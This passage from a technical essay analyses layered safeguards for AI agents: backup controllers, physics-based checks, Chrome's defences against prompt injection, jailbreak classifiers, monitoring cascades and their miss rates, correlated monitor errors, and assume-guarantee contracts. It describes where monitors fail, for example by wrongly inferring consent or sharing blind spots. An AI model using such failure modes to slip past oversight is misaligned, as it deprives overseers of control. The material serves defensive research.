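
*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for ignoring attacks on the agent's written replies and for depending on correct policies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the first limit. They also acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

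### Backup controllers for physical systems

A policy engine can hold a payment because an unpaid invoice usually does no immediate harm. A moving vehicle or a balancing robot may crash if its controller stops giving commands, so refusal is not always safe. Engineers use the Simplex architecture for such systems. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust
- a simpler backup controller that engineers can analyse
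- a monitor that switches to the backup when necessary

The monitor must switch while the backup can still recover. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can return the system to safety. Switching works only if the system is in S at that moment. Suppose that at time t the system is in state x(t), and the monitor lets the learned controller issue the command u(t). The system moves to:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

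Here F predicts the system's next state from its current state and the command. The monitor's next chance to switch is at time t+1, so it can safely allow the command only if F(x(t), u(t)) is also in S. Checking only the current state is not enough, because a single bad command could take the system out of S. If the system starts in S and the monitor applies this test at every step, the backup can always take over, provided that F is accurate.

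Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this idea to neural-network controllers. Their first system was a rod balanced upright on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and their speeds. Nobody can calculate S exactly for this system, so they estimated a smaller region inside it:

xᵀPx < 1

P is a fixed matrix chosen to make the region as large as possible. The expression on the left is an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and rises as it tips or speeds up. If one bad command could raise the index by at most 0.2, switching at 0.8 would keep the index from passing 1. Switching at 1 could be too late, since a command issued at 0.9 might take the index to 1.1.

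Nesti and colleagues checked the current state against the threshold of 1, without predicting the next state, because the processor had little time to spare and they considered their estimate of the recoverable region cautious. In their experiments, the pendulum never moved beyond recovery between checks, but their method lacks the guarantee that the one-step test would provide.

When someone pushed the rod, the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod. Once the index had fallen below 0.1, the monitor returned control to the network. This threshold is lower than the one for switching to the backup, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The slowest measured round trip took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds.

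The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor. Its backup used laser distance readings to limit the rover's speed near obstacles and stop it when it came too close. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's maximum speed, and the rover still completed the course. The backup and monitor ran in a separate virtual machine without internet access, so an attacker who took over the network's machine could not alter them directly.

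The rover also shows how easily a hidden dependence can arise. Nesti and colleagues made the safety zones at the rover's sides small, partly because the network normally could not command a speed above 1 metre per second. Avoiding the side walls therefore depended on a limit inside the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run at the higher speed is weak evidence that the zones are large enough without the limit.

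The office assistant needs a backup if it has to pay every approved invoice within 30 days. Suppose the backup is a bookkeeper who takes up to three days to make a payment. The software must then hand over any unpaid invoice by day 27, because even a reliable bookkeeper could miss the deadline if alerted later.

### Checks that use different facts

A payment can satisfy every rule about its source and still be wrong because the bill contains an error. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a similar problem in an agent that schedules engine maintenance. The agent reads sensor data and repair manuals, estimates how many operating cycles an engine has left, and orders work. A monitor that tracks sources would accept an estimate of three cycles for a healthy engine because the number came from the firm's own software. An attacker could cause such an error by slightly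 altering the sensor readings.

ConfGuard checks estimates of an engine's remaining life against physical limits. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If recent estimates imply that an engine has about 70 cycles left, a new estimate of 3 or 95 breaks these limits. ConfGuard sends the estimate to a person if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold. Operators choose the false-alarm rate they will accept, and the software sets the threshold from records of healthy runs.

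A second check runs after the agent decides how urgent the work is. Fixed rules calculate an urgency level from the same estimate of remaining life, and ConfGuard rejects the agent's decision if the two levels differ. This catches an instruction hidden in a repair manual, because the manual's text does not affect the estimate.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested both checks with Qwen3-14B as the planner:

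| | Attacks through text that changed the urgency | Attacks through sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompt only | 29% | 54% |
| Both ConfGuard checks | 0% | 12% |

The 0% follows from the design, because the second check compares the agent's urgency level with the correct one for that estimate. The 12% is more informative about how the first check performs against a real attack. In a separate test on 10,196 stretches of sensor data, the first check raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean stretches, against a target of 5%.

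The second check depends partly on the first. If altered sensor data gets past the first check, the second derives its urgency level from the corrupted estimate and may confirm the agent's mistake. Neither check covers fields of the work order other than urgency, so an injection can change one of those instead.

A monitor that tracks sources would add protection because it uses different facts from a physics check. It could block a work order that takes a value from an untrusted manual, even if the engine estimate is plausible. Arunkumar and colleagues say that physics checks and source checks reject "disjoint sets of calls", but some calls would fail both. Combining them is useful because each can catch calls that the other allows.

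### The layers of Chrome's agent

Google has described the protections around Chrome's Gemini agent, which can shop or book tickets for a user. The main threat is prompt injection from web pages. Google combines fixed rules with learned checks to make attacks "difficult and costly", a more modest aim than ruling them out.

One layer of Chrome's safeguards restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* reports that this is meant to limit data leaks between sites, and that the browser can withhold other sites' data from the model altogether. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto any that does not serve the user's goal. According to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*, Chrome also asks the user to confirm sensitive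 steps and prevents the model from reading stored passwords.

The design matrix for these layers is:

| | Critic | Site limits | User confirmation | Password protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions serve the user's goal | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent uses only relevant sites | 0 | X | 0 | 0 |
| Purchases, messages and sign-ins have the user's consent | 0 | 0 | X | 0 |
| The model cannot read stored passwords | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |

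The design can remain diagonal even if the layers overlap. For example, the critic might veto a visit to an unrelated site, but the site limits should block the visit even if the critic approves it. All four rows also depend on the browser, which plays the same role as the office assistant's execution layer.

Two of the diagonal entries are harder to verify than they look. Deciding which sites are relevant to a task takes judgement about what the user wants. Chrome also has to recognise a purchase before it can ask for consent. The office assistant's payment check can read the amount from a named field, but a browser agent may buy something by clicking an ordinary button on a page Chrome's developers have never seen.

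The critic is itself a Gemini model. 9to5Google reports that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so a web page's content cannot reach it directly. But a page can still influence the planner, which chooses the action that the metadata describes.

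## Learned monitors and the failures they share

Whether a message violates R4, which forbids instructions for serious harm, depends on what the message means. R4's component therefore has to be a learned monitor, like the critic in Chrome's agent, and the firm can only estimate how often that monitor is wrong. Adding a second monitor helps less the more often both are wrong about the same messages.

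### How learned monitors work

A learned monitor scores text by how likely it is to break a rule. The firm sets a threshold, and the scaffold blocks any text that scores above it. The monitor may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a general language model with a written policy in its prompt. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the model's answer.

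Anthropic guards Claude with trained classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the training examples come from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. The first version, from 2025, had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

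Further testing found harmful exchanges in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because two is a small number and the systems guarded different Claude models. Still, the result is a reason not to divide a component too finely, since both old classifiers served the same requirement and each lacked information that the other had.

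The combined classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic turned to a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. The first check is now a probe, a small classifier that reads the watched model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute used, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

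Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two models made fewer mistakes than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts often did poorly on long ones, and the improved probe designs did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts.

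A probe also adds a dependence to the design matrix, because it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. A firm that replaces the model has to train and test a new probe.

### What the error rates mean

A monitor can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm about something harmless. Because harmful messages are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful messages and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, and 10 of the assistant's 100,000 messages are harmful. The monitor catches 9 harmful messages but also blocks about 100 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 blocks are mistakes. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones.

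Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of a monitoring cascade. Auto mode lets Anthropic's coding agent act without asking the user to approve each action, while a monitor reviews the riskier ones. A fast check that errs on the side of blocking runs first, and a slower check that reasons step by step reviews whatever the fast check flagged.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
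|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The cascade blocks an action only if both checks flag it. The slower check can therefore remove the faster check's false alarms, but it can't correct the faster check's misses and may add its own. Letting either check block an action alone would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. This fits Bhattarai and Vu's argument that a model cannot determine authorisation from text alone. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor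 text from an outside document can persuade the monitor to approve an action.

Fixing a learned monitor can create new gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes attacks by Apollo Research, a safety testing company, that led Anthropic to strengthen the monitor. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A firm that changes its harm monitor therefore has to repeat all its tests for R4, including those the old version passed.

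A monitor's test results also depend on the model it guards. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so its monitor had very few successful attacks to stop. The comparable review mode in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

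A monitor that does well on one threat may be useless against another. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated agent runs, including some where a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and others where an injected instruction misled the agent. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A monitor that judged the conversation as a whole scored 0.96 on split requests but only 0.52 on injections. When told to judge the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on injections.

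Even the better monitor often flagged runs at the wrong time. It could flag 94% of the split-request runs with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs. But at best, its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 43% of the split-request runs. When it missed this window, it had usually flagged too early. A language model wrote all these runs, so the figures may differ on real traffic.

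### Two monitors for one requirement

Suppose the firm adds a second harm monitor and blocks any message that either monitor flags. A harmful message now gets out only if both miss it. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates. For a random harmful message, let E₁ be 1 if the first monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The chance that both miss is the average of E₁ × E₂, which by the definition of covariance is:

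P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), so:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful messages, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% if their errors are uncorrelated, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1. Even without knowing ρ, a firm can be sure that the joint miss rate is no higher than the smaller of m₁ and m₂. Similar bounds help when the firm combines different kinds of guarantee.

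Low correlation between checks helps little if one of them is poor. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so both checks missed 110. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.09, which is close to independence. Yet adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

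The study is a problem for R3, which relies on human approval. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, but the drop still suggests keeping the payment limit high enough that approval requests stay rare.

### One cause, several requirements

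Failures can also be linked across requirements. In a common-cause failure, one fault or event causes several components to fail together. Suppose each of the firm's four requirements has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If each requirement has its own component and the components fail independently, the chance that at least one requirement fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If all four requirements share a single component and fail only when it fails, that chance is 1%, but all four fail at once.

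| | Four independent components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one requirement fails | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.000001% | 1% |
| Average number of failed requirements | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With equal failure rates, separation leaves the average number of failures unchanged and makes at least one failure more likely, but it limits the damage a single failure can do. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to forward last quarter's contracts, R1 has failed, but a working recipient check still keeps the contracts inside the firm. If one shared component handled both requirements, the same failure would let the attacker get the contracts.

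In this example, a firm that could not tolerate even one breach of any requirement would do better with the shared component. In practice the failure rates probably differ, since a few lines of payment code should fail far less often than a model.

Separate components may still fail for the same reason. A fault in the execution layer or an administrator's mistake in the settings can defeat all four requirements. If the firm builds its harm monitor on the same model as the assistant, a blind spot in that model may lead the assistant to write a harmful message and the monitor to let it through.

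### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several versions of a program run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Software engineers once hoped that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with a reference program's.

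Six of the programs never failed, and 17 others were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from the two universities shared faults. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. From one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they tested only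 one small application, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it is less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

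Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. A majority vote corrects a fault that only one of the three programs has, but not one that two of them share. The firm could likewise have several agents write its payment check and hold any payment on which the versions disagree, but if every version misread the rule in the same way, the payment would still go through.

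Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that versions fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. For example, if two versions must fail together at most once in a billion runs, a million tests will probably show no joint failure even if the true rate is a hundred times higher.

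### Errors that language models share

Language models often learn from similar text, so there is good reason to expect their errors to overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

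k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% by majority vote, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. People disagree on many of the items, but Kohli estimates that this explains at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

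Using models from different developers may do little to reduce the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families, using probes to read whether each model classified a claim as true or false. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

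The joint-miss formula shows why the gain is so small. For two monitors that each miss 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both miss rates at the original ρ reduces it to 2.0%. At these rates, a firm choosing a second monitor should care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

More accurate models may also have more correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure cannot be used as ρ, because it measures how often the models' wrong answers match, not how often the models are wrong on the same question. At least one of the paper's 15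 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

None of these studies measured how often two harm monitors miss the same message. They also used ordinary questions, but an attacker would search for messages that get past both monitors. Both monitors could therefore miss the same message much more often under attack than in a random sample.

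Shared misses are hard to find in normal use because neither monitor raises an alarm. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

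Combining checks that use different information is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier outside the model caught partly different attacks, and that the two together were more robust than either alone. But using probes does not by itself make errors independent. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the errors of probes on two different models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

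### Dividing the model itself

If a developer could divide a model's parameters by subject, some of the separation could happen inside the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method called selective gradient masking. The developer sets aside some parameters for a chosen subject, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Training examples on that subject can change only those parameters, which the developer erases after training.

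One experiment erases knowledge of biology, and a higher prediction error on biology text afterwards means that more of the knowledge is gone. Because labels for training data are never complete, the researchers also traced which parameters changed when the model trained on unlabelled biology text, and found that they were mostly the ones set aside for biology. Selective gradient masking damages the model's other abilities less than an earlier method does, and it lets less of the chosen knowledge spread to other parameters.

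*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Training on hazardous examples updates only the experts the developer plans to remove, and training on general examples updates only the others. The method switches off the removable experts during training on general examples, so the remaining experts learn to work without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already had.

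This separation is incomplete because both kinds of example change the router and rely on shared parameters that stay frozen during this training. The developer has to test whether the hazardous knowledge has faded from the remaining experts.

The simpler alternative is to leave the hazardous text out of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes this approach because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Filtering produces one model that lacks the knowledge, while removable parameters would let a developer keep a full version for vetted users. Both methods require sorting the training data by subject, and both remove legitimate uses of the knowledge along with harmful ones.

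Removing knowledge from the office assistant's model could support R4 on a few well-defined subjects, though an assistant with web access might look up the removed information. It would not help with R1 to R3. Sending a contract to the client's lawyer requires the same knowledge as sending it to a stranger, so erasing that knowledge would prevent both.

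## Combining separate guarantees into one for the system

The firm now has several kinds of evidence about its office assistant. It can prove that the payment check follows its rule, but for the harm monitor it has only measured error rates. This evidence doesn't yet cover the whole assistant, because each piece depends on other parts behaving in certain ways. To combine the evidence, the firm has to write down the conditions each component needs and show that something else provides them.

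### Contracts

A contract specifies a component in two parts: what it assumes about its surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. R3, which forbids payments above $500 without human approval, depends on two components of the assistant:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Execution layer | The sandbox blocks every other route to the bank | A payment reaches the bank only if the payment check allowed that exact call |
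| Payment check | The bank receives only calls that the check allowed, unaltered; only approvers can write to the approval record | It allows a payment above $500 only if the record contains a matching approval |

The assume-guarantee rule combines such contracts. Let A be the facts that neither component provides, about the sandbox and the approval record, and let B be the execution layer's guarantee. Write ⟨X⟩ M ⟨Y⟩ for "if X holds, any system containing M satisfies Y". The rule is:

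if ⟨A⟩ layer ⟨B⟩ and ⟨A and B⟩ check ⟨R3⟩, then ⟨A⟩ layer + check ⟨R3⟩

Engineers can prove the first premise without reading the check's code, and the second without reading the layer's code. Assumption A still applies to the combined system, so the firm can use it to identify what else belongs in R3's trusted base.

Writing the assumptions down also exposes mismatches. Suppose the check reads every amount as dollars, but the layer can send payments in euros. An invoice for €480 may be worth more than $500 and still pass the check. Each program does what its programmer intended, but the check assumes that every payment is in dollars, which the layer never guaranteed.

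The same division works when one component is a small neural network, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, demonstrate. Let N be the network, S the software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they choose an intermediate property ψ and prove two statements:

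ψ(N)

for every function f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

A specialised program proves that the first statement holds for the actual network. People prove the second in a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. They don't need the network for this, because the proof covers every function with property ψ.

One example is a car that steers against a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Here ψ is the requirement that, for any two successive position readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's change of velocity is within 1.25 of the earlier reading minus twice the later one. Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road forever. Daggitt and colleagues checked the proof in four theorem provers, and proved a similar result for a medical device in one of them.

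R3 is easier because the firm needs no ψ for the language model. The second statement must hold for every f, however badly the model behaves. R4, which forbids instructions for serious harm, is much harder. Its ψ would have to express that the harm monitor recognises harmful text, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula about numbers.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

The execution layer's guarantee holds even if the payment check gives wrong verdicts, so it can be established first and then used in reasoning about the payment check. Combining guarantees is harder when two components rely on each other.

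Suppose a person can approve the office rent once for all later months. Each time the payment check passes the rent, the approval record adds an approval for the following month. The check guarantees that every payment it passes traces back to a person's decision, on the assumption that every entry in the record does. The record guarantees that its entries trace back to a person's decision, on the assumption that the payments do. Because each guarantee depends on the other, matching the assumptions to the guarantees is not enough to show that both guarantees hold.

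When two components' guarantees each assume the other's, both may fail. If someone imports an old record with a false approval, the check pays the bill, the record renews the approval, and this repeats every month. Neither component has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. In logical terms, "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" are both true when P and Q are both false.

The argument becomes valid if both guarantees hold at the start and each component relies only on what the other did at earlier steps. The firm can then argue by induction, since April's approval depends on March's payment, which depends on March's approval, and so on back to an entry that a person made. The imported record violates the first condition, and two programs that run at the same time and accept each other's provisional answers violate the second.

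Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, applies this kind of induction to groups of components nested inside larger groups. A group takes a joint step only if every member allows it, and each member allows only steps that follow its own rules. The proof, checked in the theorem prover Lean, shows that if every component and connection meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets its top-level specification. Applying the theorem to a real agent still requires proving that the running software matches the model. The specification must also list behaviours that have to remain possible, to rule out a system that refuses every task.

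### Monitors that observe different events

Much of this reasoning is unnecessary if the components share no events. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats each monitor as a finite-state machine that reads only certain kinds of event. If no two monitors read the same kind, they cannot interfere with each other, so running them together enforces all their rules. The proof relies on standard results about finite-state machines. If monitors share events, Ng and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning, which can require computation that grows exponentially with the number of monitors.

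Checking monitors separately can greatly reduce the number of states to examine. *Agentproof* turns a rule that one event must follow another within k steps into a machine with k + 2 states, so a limit of eight steps takes ten states. An engineer who checks four such monitors separately has 4 × 10 = 40 states to examine. A joint state of all four combines one state from each, so there are up to 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 joint states. Some of these combinations may never occur, but a checker has to establish that.

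Even when components share events, an engineer does not always have to examine the combinations. Monitors that can only halt the program, like Schneider's, still combine safely. An engineer can also check two rules separately to find out whether every run obeys both. Separate checks may not settle whether every run obeys at least one of them, because some runs may obey only the first rule and others only the second.

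Interference becomes a problem when a monitor changes events. Suppose the recipient check deletes confidential words from a payment's reference line instead of blocking the payment, and deletes the invoice number by mistake. If the payment check ran first, the bank receives a payment that differs from the one that check approved. Running the recipient check first fixes this. Ng and colleagues note that monitors arranged in sequence are also easy to verify, for much the same reason that a decoupled design is manageable if engineers work in the right order.

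The disjoint-events result is of little use for the office assistant. The two checks would share no events if the recipient check read only mail and the payment check read only payments, but confidential text could then leave in a payment's reference line. The firm therefore had to send payments through both checks.

Ng and colleagues' result also includes a second kind of component, an evidence gate, which accepts a task as finished only when the log contains evidence that ordinary code can verify, such as the bank's confirmation of a payment. A gate cannot make the assistant pay an invoice, but it can reject a false report that the invoice is paid. They audited 12 agent systems and found a documented gate of this kind in only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the test software for the OSWorld benchmark.

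### Specifying agent properties separately

Agentproof applies separate rules to an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. It reads the workflow from code written in any of four common agent frameworks, turns it into a graph with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible transition, and checks every path. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary mail but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A monitor would catch this only if ordinary mail arrived, but Agentproof finds the dead end in advance and returns the path that leads to it.

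Five of the 18 workflows in Agentproof's test had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step. These figures don't measure how common such defects are, because its developers wrote the workflows and put defects in deliberately. The test is more informative about speed. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

A rule that is easy to check can still be the wrong rule. Agentproof's example policy for approving software deployments requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. Read literally, the policy lets a workflow pass the check by deploying first and getting approval afterwards, which the policy's name suggests is forbidden.

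*AgentVerify* (2026) offers 23 rule templates in four families, covering memory, tool calls, requests to outside skills, and interactions with people. It treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine, so the rules concern only events that the surrounding software can observe. The developers tested several versions on 15 synthetic scenarios. A version that checked the complete log after each run scored 86.7%, and a simple baseline that checked each action on its own scored 80.0%, a difference of one scenario.

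AgentVerify also tested a version that used assume-guarantee reasoning. It divided the agent into four components, checked each under assumptions about the others, and combined the results. This version did significantly worse than the one that checked the whole log, probably because some violations involve more than one component. In one scenario, the agent writes personal data to memory and sends it out through a skill three steps later, so checking either component requires information about what the other did. The engineers divided the agent by hand, and a better set of contracts might have caught more violations. Still, the test gives no evidence that dividing the checks improves detection.

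The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives AgentVerify and Agentproof as its two examples of specifying safety properties separately and then combining them. It lists three advantages: engineers can change one family of rules without rechecking the others, reuse rules across frameworks, and give each family to a different specialist reviewer. These advantages are plausible, but neither study measured how much work they save.

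The survey rates AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias. It gives its lowest grade, "Very Low", to the evidence that checks like Agentproof's find structural defects in under a second, which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. It does not grade the claim that separate specification works.

According to the survey, writing specifications is a bigger obstacle than checking them. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but with the right meaning only 24.8%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. But a checker could still accept a rule that doesn't mean what was intended, and combining that rule with others does not correct it.

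### Three layers for information that arrives at different times

Some requirements also depend on facts that nobody has when the agent starts work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* builds its case on this. Its example is a robot in a care home. A carer asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Three layers check the robot at different stages:

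- **Intent.** Before the robot observes anything, the user layer compares its plan with the request and the home's policies. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- **Operating conditions.** Once the sensors report, the operational layer decides whether the robot may act in these surroundings. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
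- **Physical execution.** While the robot moves, the functional layer stops it if a resident steps into its way and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. For example, the functional layer assumes that the robot is somewhere it is allowed to operate and is keeping to the speed limit.

The title says that this structure is required, and part of the argument is sound. Two runs can have the same request and plan, with Room 15 free in one and the procedure under way in the other. A check that uses only the request and the plan must give the same result in both, so it will be wrong in one. By the same reasoning, no check made before the robot moves can rule out every collision.

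The paper then argues that any design with fewer than three independently certified stages must either break one of the paper's conditions or rebuild the three stages inside a single component. The second possibility weakens the conclusion considerably, because a single program could check the plan, then the room, then the movement, and the paper would count it as three hidden layers. The proof therefore shows that the checks have to happen at different times, but not that they need separate components.

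The conditions are also debatable. One requires checking intent before the agent observes anything. The office assistant cannot fully meet this when a user says "Take care of what the caterer's mail asks for", because the plan depends on the mail. The proof also requires the verdict on operating conditions to be fixed before movement begins, yet the paper's operational layer keeps checking during execution. Three layers suit a robot, but an assistant that only sends mail and pays bills has no continuous movement to control, so the third layer would serve little purpose.

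In discussing alternative views, the paper says that whether learning can replace the layered structure "remains open", but that certification demands make this unlikely. It also acknowledges that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, and that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything.

A better reason to keep the layers explicit is that an auditor can then measure and inspect each one. If one component makes all three decisions, the error rate for each decision may be hard to measure.

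### Adding up the probabilities

Suppose tests show that on a given task the intent guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the operating guarantee with probability 0.98 and the execution guarantee with probability 0.97. Their failure probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum, 0.06, since adding the three counts any joint failure more than once. The chance that all three hold is therefore at least 0.94. In general, with p for the probability that each guarantee holds:

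P(all hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This bound needs no assumption about how the failures are related. The actual figure depends on how much they overlap:

| How the failures overlap | Chance that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|
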